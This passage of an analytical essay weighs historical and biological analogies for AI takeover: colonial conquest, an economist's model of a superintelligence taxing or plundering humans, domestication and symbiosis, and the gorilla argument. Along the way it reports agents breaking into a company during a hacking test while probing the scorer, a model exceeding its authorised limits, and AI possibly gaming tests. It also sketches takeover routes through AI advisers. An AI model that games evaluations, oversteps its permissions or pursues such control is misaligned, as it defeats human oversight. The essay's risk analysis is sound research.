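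| Siam (now Thailand) | It accepted unequal treaties and gave up outlying territory, but stayed independent | Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border |
| Ethiopia | It defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Italy occupied it from 1936 to 1941 | A large army with imported rifles and artillery |
| The Mapuche of southern Chile and Argentina | They held off Spain for over two centuries. Chile and Argentina conquered them by the 1880s | They adopted horses and had no single ruler to capture |

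Some of the societies counted as independent here had still lost much of their control. Siam could not set its own tariffs freely for decades, and Japan also had to let foreigners in its ports live under foreign law. Whether Ethiopia and the Mapuche count as having resisted successfully depends on the end date. In 1900 Ethiopia was free and the Mapuche were not, but someone judging in 1850 would have called the Mapuche a clear example of successful resistance.

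One question for the analogy with Ethiopia and Japan is whether people could acquire a superintelligence's advantage. An imported rifle worked as well for an Ethiopian soldier as for an Italian one, and Japanese engineers could learn to build steamships within a generation. If a superintelligence's advantage lay in how well and how fast it thought, people could not acquire it by buying a few machines and training with them. They could perhaps use other AIs of similar ability, but only if those AIs reliably served them. People could more easily reproduce Siam's position between competing powers if there were several rival superintelligences and none wanted another to control human territory. Even in that position, Siam lost the territory that Britain and France wanted most.

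When Cortés and Pizarro each seized an emperor, they gained some control over the officials and tribute he commanded. A reader citing Restall's book in a comment on the transcript of Kokotajlo's talk added that the Spaniards reused the existing systems of tribute and forced labour and worked through local elites. The Mapuche had no comparable ruler to seize, so Spain would have had to defeat them group by group. A highly centralised society may be able to organise a stronger defence, but it can also be easier to take over whole. Modern states run their payments, communications and power supplies through shared networks, so in this respect they could be more like the Incas than the Mapuche.

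### Which countries Europeans colonised

A few contrasting cases can correct a one-sided story, but they cannot show how common colonisation was. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) comes closest to showing this. It covers 111 present-day countries outside Europe, which hold about 95 per cent of the world's non-European population. Western European powers colonised 92 of them (83 per cent) at some time. The other 19 are seven former Soviet republics in Central Asia and the Caucasus, five East Asian countries (China, Japan, Mongolia, South Korea and Taiwan), and Thailand, Nepal, Afghanistan, Iran, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Liberia.

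The 17 per cent counted as uncolonised include the seven former Soviet republics, which Russia ruled, and Korea and Taiwan, which Japan ruled. If those nine count as losses of self-government, the total rises from 92 to 101 out of 111, or 91 per cent. Ertan and colleagues do count Ethiopia as colonised, because of Italy's five-year occupation. Their definition suits a study of Western European overseas empires, but someone interested in the fate of weaker societies needs a broader one.

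They tested three kinds of predictor. For development before 1500, they used how long a country had practised agriculture, its history of organised states, and its technology in 1500, including writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. For geography, they used latitude and the distance from a port in north-western France, by sea and over land. For disease, they used a measure of how suitable each place was for malaria.

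Countries with longer histories of agriculture and statehood and with better technology were less likely to become colonies, and Europeans colonised them later if at all. The same was true of countries farther from Europe and from the equator. Malaria delayed colonisation but did not clearly prevent it. All the predictors together accounted for about 56 per cent of the variation in whether Europeans colonised a country, by a standard measure of fit. Early development alone accounted for about 25 per cent, and geography and disease alone for about 50 per cent. These shares overlap because early development was correlated with location. The published version, *Who Was Colonized and When?* (Ertan et al., 2016), reports that the results for location and disease depend more on which countries the sample includes than the results for early development do.

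The useful finding for AI forecasts is that colonisation was less likely where the gap in technology and organisation was smaller. The timing of European expansion fits this pattern. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies by region* (2023) counts the present-day countries that were colonies of eight European powers. According to the figures reproduced in Voronoi's *Charting the Historical Prevalence of European Overseas Colonies*, the total was 21 in 1550, 45 in 1800, 32 in 1850 after much of Latin America had become independent, and 84 in 1900. Europeans gained most of Africa between 1850 and 1900, when industry had widened their lead and quinine had made malaria less deadly to them. If the capability gap is what matters, a superintelligence would resemble the Europeans of 1900 more than those of 1500, and its lead would probably be far larger than theirs.

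Counting by present-day country also hides some of the most relevant facts. The conquest of the Inca empire counts as several colonisations because its lands now belong to several states. The Mapuche do not appear at all because their territory lies within Chile and Argentina, which count as early colonies. This way of counting may partly explain why Ertan and colleagues find that long-established states were safer, while Hennessy finds that in the Americas the organised empires fell first. A long history probably helped a state most when it also had steel, firearms and cavalry, which the Ottomans and the Chinese had and the Aztecs did not.

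The end of colonial rule is equally hard to interpret from a list of countries. Ertan and colleagues note that in many places independence went to the colonisers' descendants rather than to the colonised people. Australia governs itself today, but a table recording its independence does not show what happened to the Aboriginal societies that governed themselves before 1788.

### The six steps applied to an AI takeover

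In Kokotajlo's cases, roughly speaking, a small party with better weapons and more experience makes itself useful to one side in a local conflict, survives its first battles, and uses each success to gain more followers. The table lists the conditions that helped and how far each would hold for a superintelligence.

| Condition | For a superintelligence |
|---|---|
| Opponents were divided, and some wanted a strong ally | Present. States and companies compete, and many would want such an AI on their side |
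| The newcomers could survive the early fights | Unknown. People might notice the AI and shut it down while it was still weak |
| Opponents misjudged what the newcomers would do | Unknown. People have discussed the danger for years, but they cannot reliably tell what an AI is aiming at |
| The newcomers wanted control | Unknown |
| Disease weakened the opponents (in Mexico and Peru) | Unknown. An AI could try to cause an epidemic, but would not bring one by accident as the Spaniards did |

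Kokotajlo's most useful suggestion concerns the first condition. He imagines a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than the war between humans and robots that people often imagine. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't. This would not require a new kind of weapon, but it would require a faction that believed it was using the AI, much as the Tlaxcalans could reasonably believe they were using Cortés.

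The most important difference is that people would build the AI. The Aztecs had no say in what Cortés wanted and no chance to test him before he arrived. Developers can train an AI, examine it and restrict what it can reach, which might block the mechanism early on. But the AI would start with some advantages that Cortés lacked. He needed interpreters and knew little about Mexico, whereas an AI trained on human writing would know its opponents' languages, laws and quarrels, and might already be running on their computers.

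The fifth step is to look for similar cases with different outcomes, which include Japan, Siam, Ethiopia, the Mapuche and Afonso's defeat at Aden. In each case the local side faced a better-equipped party, so a lead in technology was not sufficient for conquest. After these steps, the conquests still support the claim that a small party can win control without starting with most of the power. We cannot infer from them how likely a superintelligence would be to try to win control or to succeed.

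Colonial conquests give even less evidence about what an AI would want. The conquistadors wanted gold, land, titles and converts, and they came from a society that honoured men who won them. Some Spaniards, such as Las Casas, pitied the conquered and lobbied the crown on their behalf. These are human motives, and the history of Mexico doesn't show whether a superintelligence would have anything like them. The conquistadors also had a practical reason to keep local people alive, because they depended on them for food and as porters, soldiers and mine workers. Some economists think a superintelligence would also have a practical reason to keep humans alive.

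### Would a stronger party gain from restraint?

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts the most pessimistic assumptions about a superintelligence: it wants resources, gives human welfare no weight, and is stronger than people. He argues that it could still have selfish reasons not to take everything, and considers four situations, each worse for people than the one before.

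- A government can still punish the AI. If punishing a theft costs people less than putting up with it, the threat is credible and the AI does better by trading.
- The AI is too strong to punish, but people can flee to rival AIs. It then takes only a limited share, because people who lose everything would leave.
- The AI has no rivals and people cannot leave. It taxes them like a dictator who expects to rule for a long time, since people who keep nothing have little reason to produce.
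- The AI has only one chance to take from people. They produce just enough to live on unless it pays in advance, since it cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet. Thompson adapts this case from a study of trade with bandits in west central Africa.

The case of the unrivalled AI is closest to the usual picture of superintelligence, and its mathematics is short. Suppose the AI can tax people and receive T in every period. Or it can take everything now and receive S, after which it gets only s in each later period because people produce less. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it places on a gain one period away compared with the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

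δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the discounted loss of future output, and the right side is the extra gain from seizing everything today. With invented values of S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI prefers to tax if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan, so he thinks it would probably meet this threshold. He also warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could make a powerful one more willing to plunder.

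Thompson's argument offers some reassurance that people would survive in this situation, but they would not govern themselves. He calls the AI a "rational autocrat" and says the same reasoning applies to slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, health care and education as far as these increased output.

The argument depends on T being larger than s, meaning that the AI gets more each year from taxing people than it would get after taking everything they have. That is plausible if people do the work. But if machines can run the seized mines and farms and bring in 50 a year, then s = 50, which is more than the 40 the AI could collect in tax, and it does better by taking everything however patient it is. With δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and seizure is worth 550. Patience now makes seizure more attractive, because seizure brings in more than taxing in every later year.

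Thompson thinks an AI would want human output because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence could produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or 100 machine designs, while a person could produce either 1 kilogram of zinc or a hundredth of a design. To make a kilogram of zinc, the AI gives up one design, while the person gives up only a hundredth of one. Both gain if the AI concentrates on designs and buys zinc from the person for more than a hundredth of a design but less than a whole design per kilogram.

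In the same example, the gains from trade may do little to protect anyone. The person's hour of work saves the AI 36 seconds. If the AI could use the land, energy and materials that keep the person alive for that hour to produce more than it makes in 36 seconds, it gains by taking them and doing without the zinc. Comparative advantage shows that trade benefits both parties when each keeps what it owns, but it gives the stronger party no reason to respect the weaker one's ownership.

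Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might harm them by accident, such as through pollution. People might then pay it to do less damage, if the costs of agreeing on terms and enforcing them were low enough. But people cannot pay an AI that wants nothing they can offer, and if it wants something they own, it may be strong enough to take it. An AI that does not need human labour may still want the land and minerals that people use. Threatening to stop work would not deter it, because the land and ore exist whether or not people work.

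Colonial history partly supports both Thompson and his critics. Spain's rulers had a strong interest in keeping workers and taxpayers alive, and they kept much of the old tribute system. Yet the Indigenous population collapsed, partly because the rulers could not control epidemics and partly because individual colonists gained from working people to death even when the crown lost. Elsewhere in the Americas, colonisers who ran short of local workers imported enslaved Africans and, later, indentured labourers. The colonisers' demand for labour did not protect the people who already lived there once workers could be brought from elsewhere. An AI could similarly replace human workers by building robots.

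When newcomers mainly wanted land, local people had even less to bargain with. Ertan and colleagues point out that Canada, Argentina and Australia had plenty of space for European farmers because these places had little or no settled agriculture. Most people in those countries today descend from newcomers. Disease and low population density also contributed to this, so the newcomers' desire for land rather than labour cannot fully explain it.

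A stronger party may also hold back because the land isn't worth the war needed to take it. Spain fought the Mapuche for decades, found the war expensive and the rewards small, and from 1641 made treaties that left the Mapuche most of their territory. By the 1880s Chile wanted the land for wheat and had railways, telegraphs and repeating rifles. It took the territory within a few years.

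## Domestication and symbiosis

For thousands of years, people have fed and protected weaker species that are useful to them, such as sheep kept for wool. Forecasters who doubt that a superintelligence would behave like Cortés therefore often use domestication as an analogy instead. Some expect developers to breed gentleness into AI, and others hope that AI will be a good owner of humans. These forecasts rely on different facts about domestication, so each needs its own test.

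### How biologists define domestication

*Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* lists about fifty published definitions and compares them on nine points, including whether one party must control the other and whether both must benefit. In one of the best-known definitions, the archaeologist Melinda Zeder describes a relationship lasting many generations in which one organism gains a large influence over the care and reproduction of another, and so gets a more predictable supply of something it wants. The other organism also benefits, because it does better than members of its kind outside the relationship.

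Zeder classes domestication as mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both. Biologists measure this benefit by survival and offspring, not by welfare.

Zeder also distinguishes three routes into domestication:

- On the commensal route, animals come to human settlements for food, and closer ties develop later. Dogs and cats probably came this way.
- On the prey route, hunters begin to manage the herds they used to kill, as they did with goats, sheep and cattle.
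- On the directed route, people set out to domesticate a species for a purpose they already have in mind, as they probably did with donkeys.

*Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?* rates species domesticated by the directed route as easier to domesticate, because that route has fewer stages at which the process can fail.

Domestication by the commensal route can happen without anyone planning it. On some Caribbean reefs, damselfish live with swarms of tiny shrimp-like animals called mysids. The fish drive off the mysids' predators, and the mysids' waste fertilises the algae that the fish eat. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* treats the damselfish as the mysids' domesticator.

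The start of such a relationship also doesn't reveal how it will develop. Red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, moved towards people when farmers began growing rice in dry fields. According to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025), more than 500 years passed before chickens became part of the human diet. Anyone judging the relationship in its first few centuries would have missed chickens' use as food, which now determines how nearly all of them live.

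Lord and colleagues don't accept that domestication is always mutualism, because the benefit to humans is hard to prove. Farming gave people more food but also worse teeth and new diseases, such as measles, which most likely came from a cattle virus. Lord and colleagues propose calling a population domestic if it can't sustain itself outside a human-made environment. Under this definition, domestic animals need not be tame, useful or controlled, and between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Kohl's objection about bed bugs applies here, since an insect can depend on people without benefiting them. But the definition is useful because it separates dependence from gentleness, which people tend to confuse when they compare AI to a dog.

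### The Russian fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia to test whether selecting for tameness alone would also produce other features common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut later took over the work, and her paper *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) describes the first forty years.

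An experimenter tested each pup monthly, from the age of one month until six or seven months, by offering it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then sorted the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. The team bred only the tamest, which in later years meant 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The team did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any lasting change would come from breeding.

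By the sixth generation some pups were so friendly that the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite". These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 2 per cent of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. The share rose to 18 per cent in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. Trut reports that it reached 70 to 80 per cent by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations.

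To separate inheritance from upbringing, the researchers gave newborn pups to foster mothers and moved embryos between tame and aggressive females. They concluded that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Levels of certain stress hormones in the selected foxes' blood also fell. After 12 generations they were little more than half those in other farmed foxes, and after about 30 generations they had halved again.

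The claims about ears and coats have held up less well. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the animals' ancestors to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. In 1928 a fur promoter named Leo Frank supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia. White patches and floppy ears already existed on the Canadian farms, so selection for tameness in Siberia did not create them. White patches were more common in the selected foxes than in the unselected ones (12 per cent against 1 per cent), but nobody had shown that tamer foxes were more likely to have them, and chance could produce a difference of that size in such small populations.

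Trut disputes this. She told Science News (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*) that less than 10 per cent of the fur-farm foxes were not very fearful or aggressive. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, a published reply, accepts some of the points about the foxes' history but calls the criteria for a domestication trait too restrictive. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* instead attributes the features that domestic animals share to changes in how they reproduce.

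None of these critics denies that the foxes became friendlier. Lord and colleagues call the project a powerful study of the genetics of behaviour, and say it worked quickly because some founders were already unusually calm. Breeders can quickly make an existing trait common, but this is much harder when the trait is scarce. Trut's group also tried wild river otters, but only eight of the fifty they caught contributed to the next generation.

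### Breeding dogs and training AI

Breeders have a formula for how fast selection works:

R = h²S

S is the average score of the animals chosen as parents minus the average of the whole population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. R is the expected rise in the average from one generation to the next. Suppose keepers score foxes for friendliness from 0 to 10, the average is 4, and the chosen parents average 7, so S is 3. If we use the foxes' 35 per cent as the heritability, R is 0.35 × 3, or 1.05, and the next generation should average about 5. The rest of the parents' advantage came from luck and circumstances, which their pups don't inherit.

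AI developers can avoid this loss. They first train a model to predict an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. They then have it attempt tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every copy of the finished model has the same numbers. Training is much faster than breeding and passes on its results more faithfully, which supports the comparison with dogs. The starting material also supports it, because human writing contains many examples of patience and kindness, although it contains many of fraud and cruelty too.

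Breeders and developers both select for a test score, but they care about behaviour outside the test. If the scored and unscored traits are equally heritable and equally variable, the expected gain in the unscored trait is the gain in the scored one multiplied by the genetic correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.9, a gain of 1.05 in the foxes' test brings a gain of about 0.95 in the unscored trait. With a correlation of 0.2, it brings only 0.21, and with a negative correlation, selection makes the unscored trait worse. AI models have no genes, so the formula doesn't literally apply, but anyone who compares training to dog breeding is assuming that something like this correlation is high.

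There is good reason to think the foxes' behavior in the test reflected their real disposition. They had no idea what the test was for, and the fall in their stress hormones suggests that people frightened them less. An AI, unlike a fox, may be able to tell that it is being tested and work out what will score well. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability in July 2026. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. To strengthen the comparison, researchers would need an equivalent of the hormone measurements, meaning evidence from inside the model that developers had not used as a target in training.

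Other events of 2026 count against the idea that training already makes AI as dependable as Barnett's golden retriever. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published that August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Developers had been selecting models for obedience for years, yet one of the most capable was still less obedient than its makers wanted.

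OpenAI found the fault and withheld the model, much as Belyaev's team refused to breed from a fox that bit, so the episode is also evidence that the selection process was working. We can't infer from it how often training fails, because a company has little reason to announce that a model behaved as expected.

A more important difference is that breeders have never produced an animal that could outwit them. They can recover from some mistakes by caging a vicious fox or having a dangerous dog put down. A bull is far stronger than a farmer, and after some ten thousand years of domestication, bulls still kill people. Farmers therefore rely on fences and nose rings as well as on the animals' temperament. If a superintelligence could get past any restraint people built, they would have only its temperament to rely on.

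Today's AI systems meet Lord and colleagues' condition for being domestic because they depend on people for power and chips, but that dependence could end without any change in their temperament. *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* points out that domestication is reversible and that domestic animals can establish wild populations. Dingoes descend from dogs that people brought to Australia several thousand years ago, and they now live and hunt without human help.

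### Humans as pets or livestock

Domestic mammals have done extremely well, judged by total weight. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domestic mammals together. The combined weight of people and domestic mammals has since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes. Wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the research group works. Wild mammals therefore make up about 5 per cent of the total, and Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) gives the same figure for 2020. In 2023 the same group put domestic mammals at about 630 million tonnes and people at about 390 million. By these estimates, domestic mammals outweigh wild ones by about ten to one.

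The figure for wild mammals is the least certain, because nobody has counted most species. Critics who extrapolated from local population densities got 55 million tonnes for only 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that ten species made up about 85 per cent of this weight, and that the method gave unreasonably high population estimates. But even if wild mammals weighed twice the current estimate, they would make up only about 10 per cent of the total.

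The decline of wild mammals also began long before farming. Our World in Data estimates that wild land mammals weighed about 120 million tonnes in total 100,000 years ago and 90 million tonnes by 10,000 years ago.

Domestic species have been unusually safe from extinction too. The National Academies' *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) reports that no domestic animal had died out. Cattle number more than a billion, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, disappeared in 1627. Someone who cared only about human survival might therefore want people to become domestic animals. But domestic species, like pets, include only animals that people found worth keeping, so their record can't show whether an AI would find humans worth keeping.

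People usually look after livestock only as long as the animals bring in more than they cost. The United States had over 25 million horses and mules around 1920, but only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could work as well as before, but tractors and trucks did the same work more cheaply. Farmers mostly stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter. The decline stopped because some people still wanted horses to ride.

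Affection can protect an animal that has no economic use, but that protection may fail when the owner's circumstances change. When Britain entered the Second World War in September 1939, Londoners had about 400,000 cats and dogs killed within a week, according to the historian Hilda Kean. No law required it and no bombs had fallen, but many owners expected food shortages and air raids and thought a quick death was kinder. The Russian foxes were in a similar position. They were affectionate and the staff were fond of them, but the institute covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of the foxes it culled. When that income and its state funding dried up in the 1990s, the institute could not afford feed and cut the breeding herd from 700 to 100.

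Some animals survive their owners' loss of interest by feeding themselves, but most of these still depend on people indirectly. Lord and colleagues describe a study that used cameras to monitor a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms over 4,000 nights and recorded cats only at farms that were still in use. The cats needed the shelter and food that come with a working farm, even if they didn't need anyone's affection. People who had forgotten how to run their own farms and power stations could be just as vulnerable if an AI stopped running them.

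It is hard to say what a superintelligence would get from keeping people. Thompson's argument that it would want their labour fails if machines can do the same work more cheaply, as they did with horses. It might want to study people, but a few thousand could be enough for that. It might also like them, but people's liking for dogs has a long evolutionary history, partly connected with how they respond to their own young, and an AI would not share that history. Developers might be able to train an AI to care about people, but then the hope of being a well-kept pet would depend on the same training that the comparison with dog breeding was supposed to give reason to trust.

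A keeper that is fond of its animals may still change them. If an AI bred people as strictly as Trut's team bred foxes, about 95 per cent of men and 80 per cent of women would have no children. There is only thin evidence that domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives, which is the reason some writers give for expecting kept humans to become less intelligent. Lord and colleagues reviewed the literature on seven domestic species in 2019 and found good support for a smaller brain relative to body size only in pigs. The selected foxes' brains had not shrunk. The loss of control over reproduction is much better documented and is part of Zeder's definition of domestication.

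### Mutualism, commensalism and parasitism

People who dislike being compared to pets often prefer the term "symbiosis" because it sounds like a partnership of equals. Biologists also use the term for associations that harm one partner, and they classify all symbioses by their effects on each partner.

| Type | Effect on one partner | Effect on the other | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | Gains | Gains | Bees feed on nectar and carry pollen between flowers |
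| Commensalism | Gains | Little or none | Barnacles ride on a whale |
| Parasitism | Gains | Loses | A tapeworm feeds in a person's gut |

Two species can move from one type of symbiosis to another, such as from mutualism to parasitism, when conditions change. Many plants give sugar to fungi around their roots and receive phosphate in return. If a farmer spreads enough phosphate fertiliser, the plant no longer needs the fungus but may keep giving it sugar, and the fungus becomes more like a parasite. The claim that humans and AI live in symbiosis could therefore stay true for decades while the relationship got steadily worse for people.

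Mutual need helps a mutualism last, but each side usually needs a service rather than a particular partner. Cicadas live on plant sap, which lacks important nutrients, and bacteria inside their bodies make what is missing. This partnership is many millions of years old, yet Matsuura and colleagues reported in 2018 that several Japanese cicada species had lost one of their two bacterial partners and now housed a fungus instead. The fungus was closely related to parasites that kill cicadas. An AI might similarly always need electricity and repairs without needing people to provide them.

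Partners also have a reason to treat each other well if they can reproduce only together. Sachs and Wilcox tested this in 2006 with a jellyfish and the algae that live in its tissues. In one group, algae could pass only from parent jellyfish to offspring, so they did well only if their host did. In another, algae could spread between unrelated jellyfish, and they evolved to multiply and leave faster, while their hosts grew less. Software is more like the algae in the second group, because a company can copy a model to new machines whether or not its present users have children or even stay alive.

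Sanctions can keep a partnership going when the partners' interests differ. Soybeans house bacteria in small lumps on their roots and feed them in exchange for nitrogen that the bacteria take from the air. Kiers and colleagues (2003) surrounded some of these lumps with a gas mixture containing no nitrogen, so the bacteria inside had none to supply. The plants apparently responded by cutting these bacteria's oxygen supply, and the bacteria reproduced only about half as much as the others. A soybean can do this because it controls the bacteria's supplies and reacts when the nitrogen stops. People have comparable power over AI as long as they control its electricity and can tell when it is failing them. OpenAI used that power when it shelved its model. A superintelligence that ran its own power stations could ignore a threat to cut its electricity, and might be able to impose sanctions on people.

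### What happened to the mitochondria

The most durable symbiosis we know of began 1.5 to 2 billion years ago, when a bacterium came to live inside another cell. Its descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of the usable energy in the cells of animals and plants. The arrangement meets all the usual conditions for stability: each side needs the other, mitochondria pass to new cells when the old cell divides, and the cell can break down mitochondria that work badly.

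In the process, the bacterium's descendants came to vastly outnumber their free-living ancestors but lost the ability to live alone. A free-living bacterium usually has thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37. They contain over a thousand kinds of protein, but their own genes encode only 13 of them. Genes in the cell's nucleus encode nearly all the others, so the cell largely controls how its mitochondria grow and divide.

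The host cell usually can't survive without its mitochondria either, but there is at least one exception. In 2016 Karnkowska and colleagues described a single-celled organism from a chinchilla's gut that had lost its mitochondria. It lives where there is little oxygen, so it had less use for them as a source of energy, and the extremely old partnership ended because the organism had acquired genes from other bacteria that did the mitochondria's last essential job.

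A forecaster who hopes that humans and AI will merge should therefore say which of them would be the mitochondrion. Mitochondria have survived in enormous numbers, but they lost all their independence, without being conquered and probably without any single step that would have looked like a defeat.

### Three proposals for a union with AI

The best-known early proposal is *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. It begins with the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the wasp, whose larvae feed inside the fig. Licklider wanted people and computers to form a similarly close partnership in thinking. People would set the goals, ask the questions and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. He had recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think,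 for example by finding figures and plotting graphs.

Under Licklider's plan, the computer would need people for goals and judgement, but he presented this symbiosis as a temporary stage. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does. The stage might last ten years or five hundred, he wrote, and would be the most creative and exciting period in human intellectual history. The fig and its wasp are a poor model for such a stage because neither is replacing the other. Licklider's proposal is better evidence about how people might work with computers than about how they would live with a superintelligence.

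In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection begins to act on the combination. An evolutionary individual is a unit that selection acts on as a whole, such as a cell with its mitochondria or an animal made of billions of cells. They describe the idea as speculative.

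For selection to act in this way, combinations of people and AI would have to differ from one another, and the people and AI in the more successful combinations would have to spread together. This could happen if each community had its own AI, which people maintained and handed on to their children, and if the communities with the best partnerships grew fastest. It seems less likely if one successful AI can copy itself into every community overnight, like the algae that moved freely between jellyfish. The AI would also have to keep needing something from people, such as energy, maintenance or new members for the community. If it could get these elsewhere, the union would last only as long as doing so was more trouble than keeping people. Even if the union lasted, people might become like mitochondria, unable to live independently.

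Gregory Stock, a biophysicist who has written a book on AI and the future of humanity, thinks an AI would have little reason to get rid of people because they are so useful to it. *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* (Stock, 2026), an extract from the book, imagines a moderately clever AI deciding what it would like humans to do. The AI would have them build power stations and chip factories, mine rare minerals, and put AI in charge of more and more systems, while believing that all this was their own idea. Stock points out that people are already doing these things, and that they are cheap. He also thinks people and AI have little to fight over, since water is bad for machines and the cold and emptiness of space would suit them better.

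The part about space is doubtful because computers produce a great deal of heat, which is harder to get rid of in a vacuum, where there is no air or water to carry it away. His argument about servants describes the present reasonably well, but it depends on people being the cheapest way to get the work done. If an AI did tire of people, he writes, it could wait a hundred years while they helped it build robots able to do everything that humans now do. It would then no longer need people, who would depend on it for food, transport, power and communication. In Stock's scenario, which he doesn't expect to happen, the AI turns itself off, with no need to attack anyone, and people are left like the cats on an abandoned farm.

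## Replacement by a rival or a successor

In Stock's scenario, people suffer because the AI stops working for them. A more common fear is that AI will keep working and take their place. At least three mechanisms can lead to replacement:

- The stronger party destroys something the weaker party needs, as a side effect of doing something else. Palm-oil growers in Borneo would have cleared the forest even if no orangutans had lived there.
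- The two parties compete for the same resource or role. Grey squirrels from North America eat much the same food as Britain's red squirrels and have displaced them from most of England, partly by carrying a virus that kills them.
- The older party hands over to the newer one or merges with it, as a retiring doctor hands over her practice.

Each mechanism calls for a different remedy. A stronger party can often avoid accidental harm while giving up fairly little, for instance by setting aside a reserve for the weaker one. It must give up more to spare a competitor, because the two want some of the same things. When an older party hands over to a successor, the important questions are whether it agreed freely and whether the successor is worth having.

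Real cases often mix these mechanisms. Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in sixteen years. Numbers fell most steeply where people had cleared the forest, but most of the lost animals had lived in forest that was still standing, where hunters probably killed many of them.

### The argument from humans and other apes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the best-known comparison its name, "the gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reprints, he says that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one people allow them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, developed a fuller version, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from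 first principles* (2020). Combining the two gives roughly this argument:

1. People largely control what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
3. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than they are.
4. These AIs will act independently in pursuit of large-scale goals.
5. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
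6. So these AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) moves quickly from human power over other species to the problem of keeping power forever over machines more powerful than us. He thinks the danger lies in people giving machines badly specified objectives. Ngo spends more time on premises 4 and 5. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he is most confident that people will build much more intelligent AIs and least confident that these AIs will pursue large-scale goals. He also worries that his reasoning about their goals treats AIs too much like people.

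Facts about apes support only the first two premises. They can't show what an AI will want, or whether it will want anything. Mike Brock, a blogger, criticizes this gap in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (2026), saying that the gorilla analogy makes listeners picture helplessness without establishing which of a machine's capacities would give it power over people who oppose it. His criticism is fair to the short version heard in interviews, but less fair to Ngo, who discusses technology, coordination and the speed of AI development.

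Even premise 2 is open to dispute. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* makes the same point with elephants and moths. It also suggests that human dominance may come from storing knowledge in culture and tools, more than from individual ability. Carlsmith agrees that a single person without education or equipment might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

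These objections weaken the claim that any lead in intelligence brings control, but they may offer little reassurance about AI. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of what human culture has accumulated, and many copies could work together, so it would have the advantage that chimpanzees lacked over mice.

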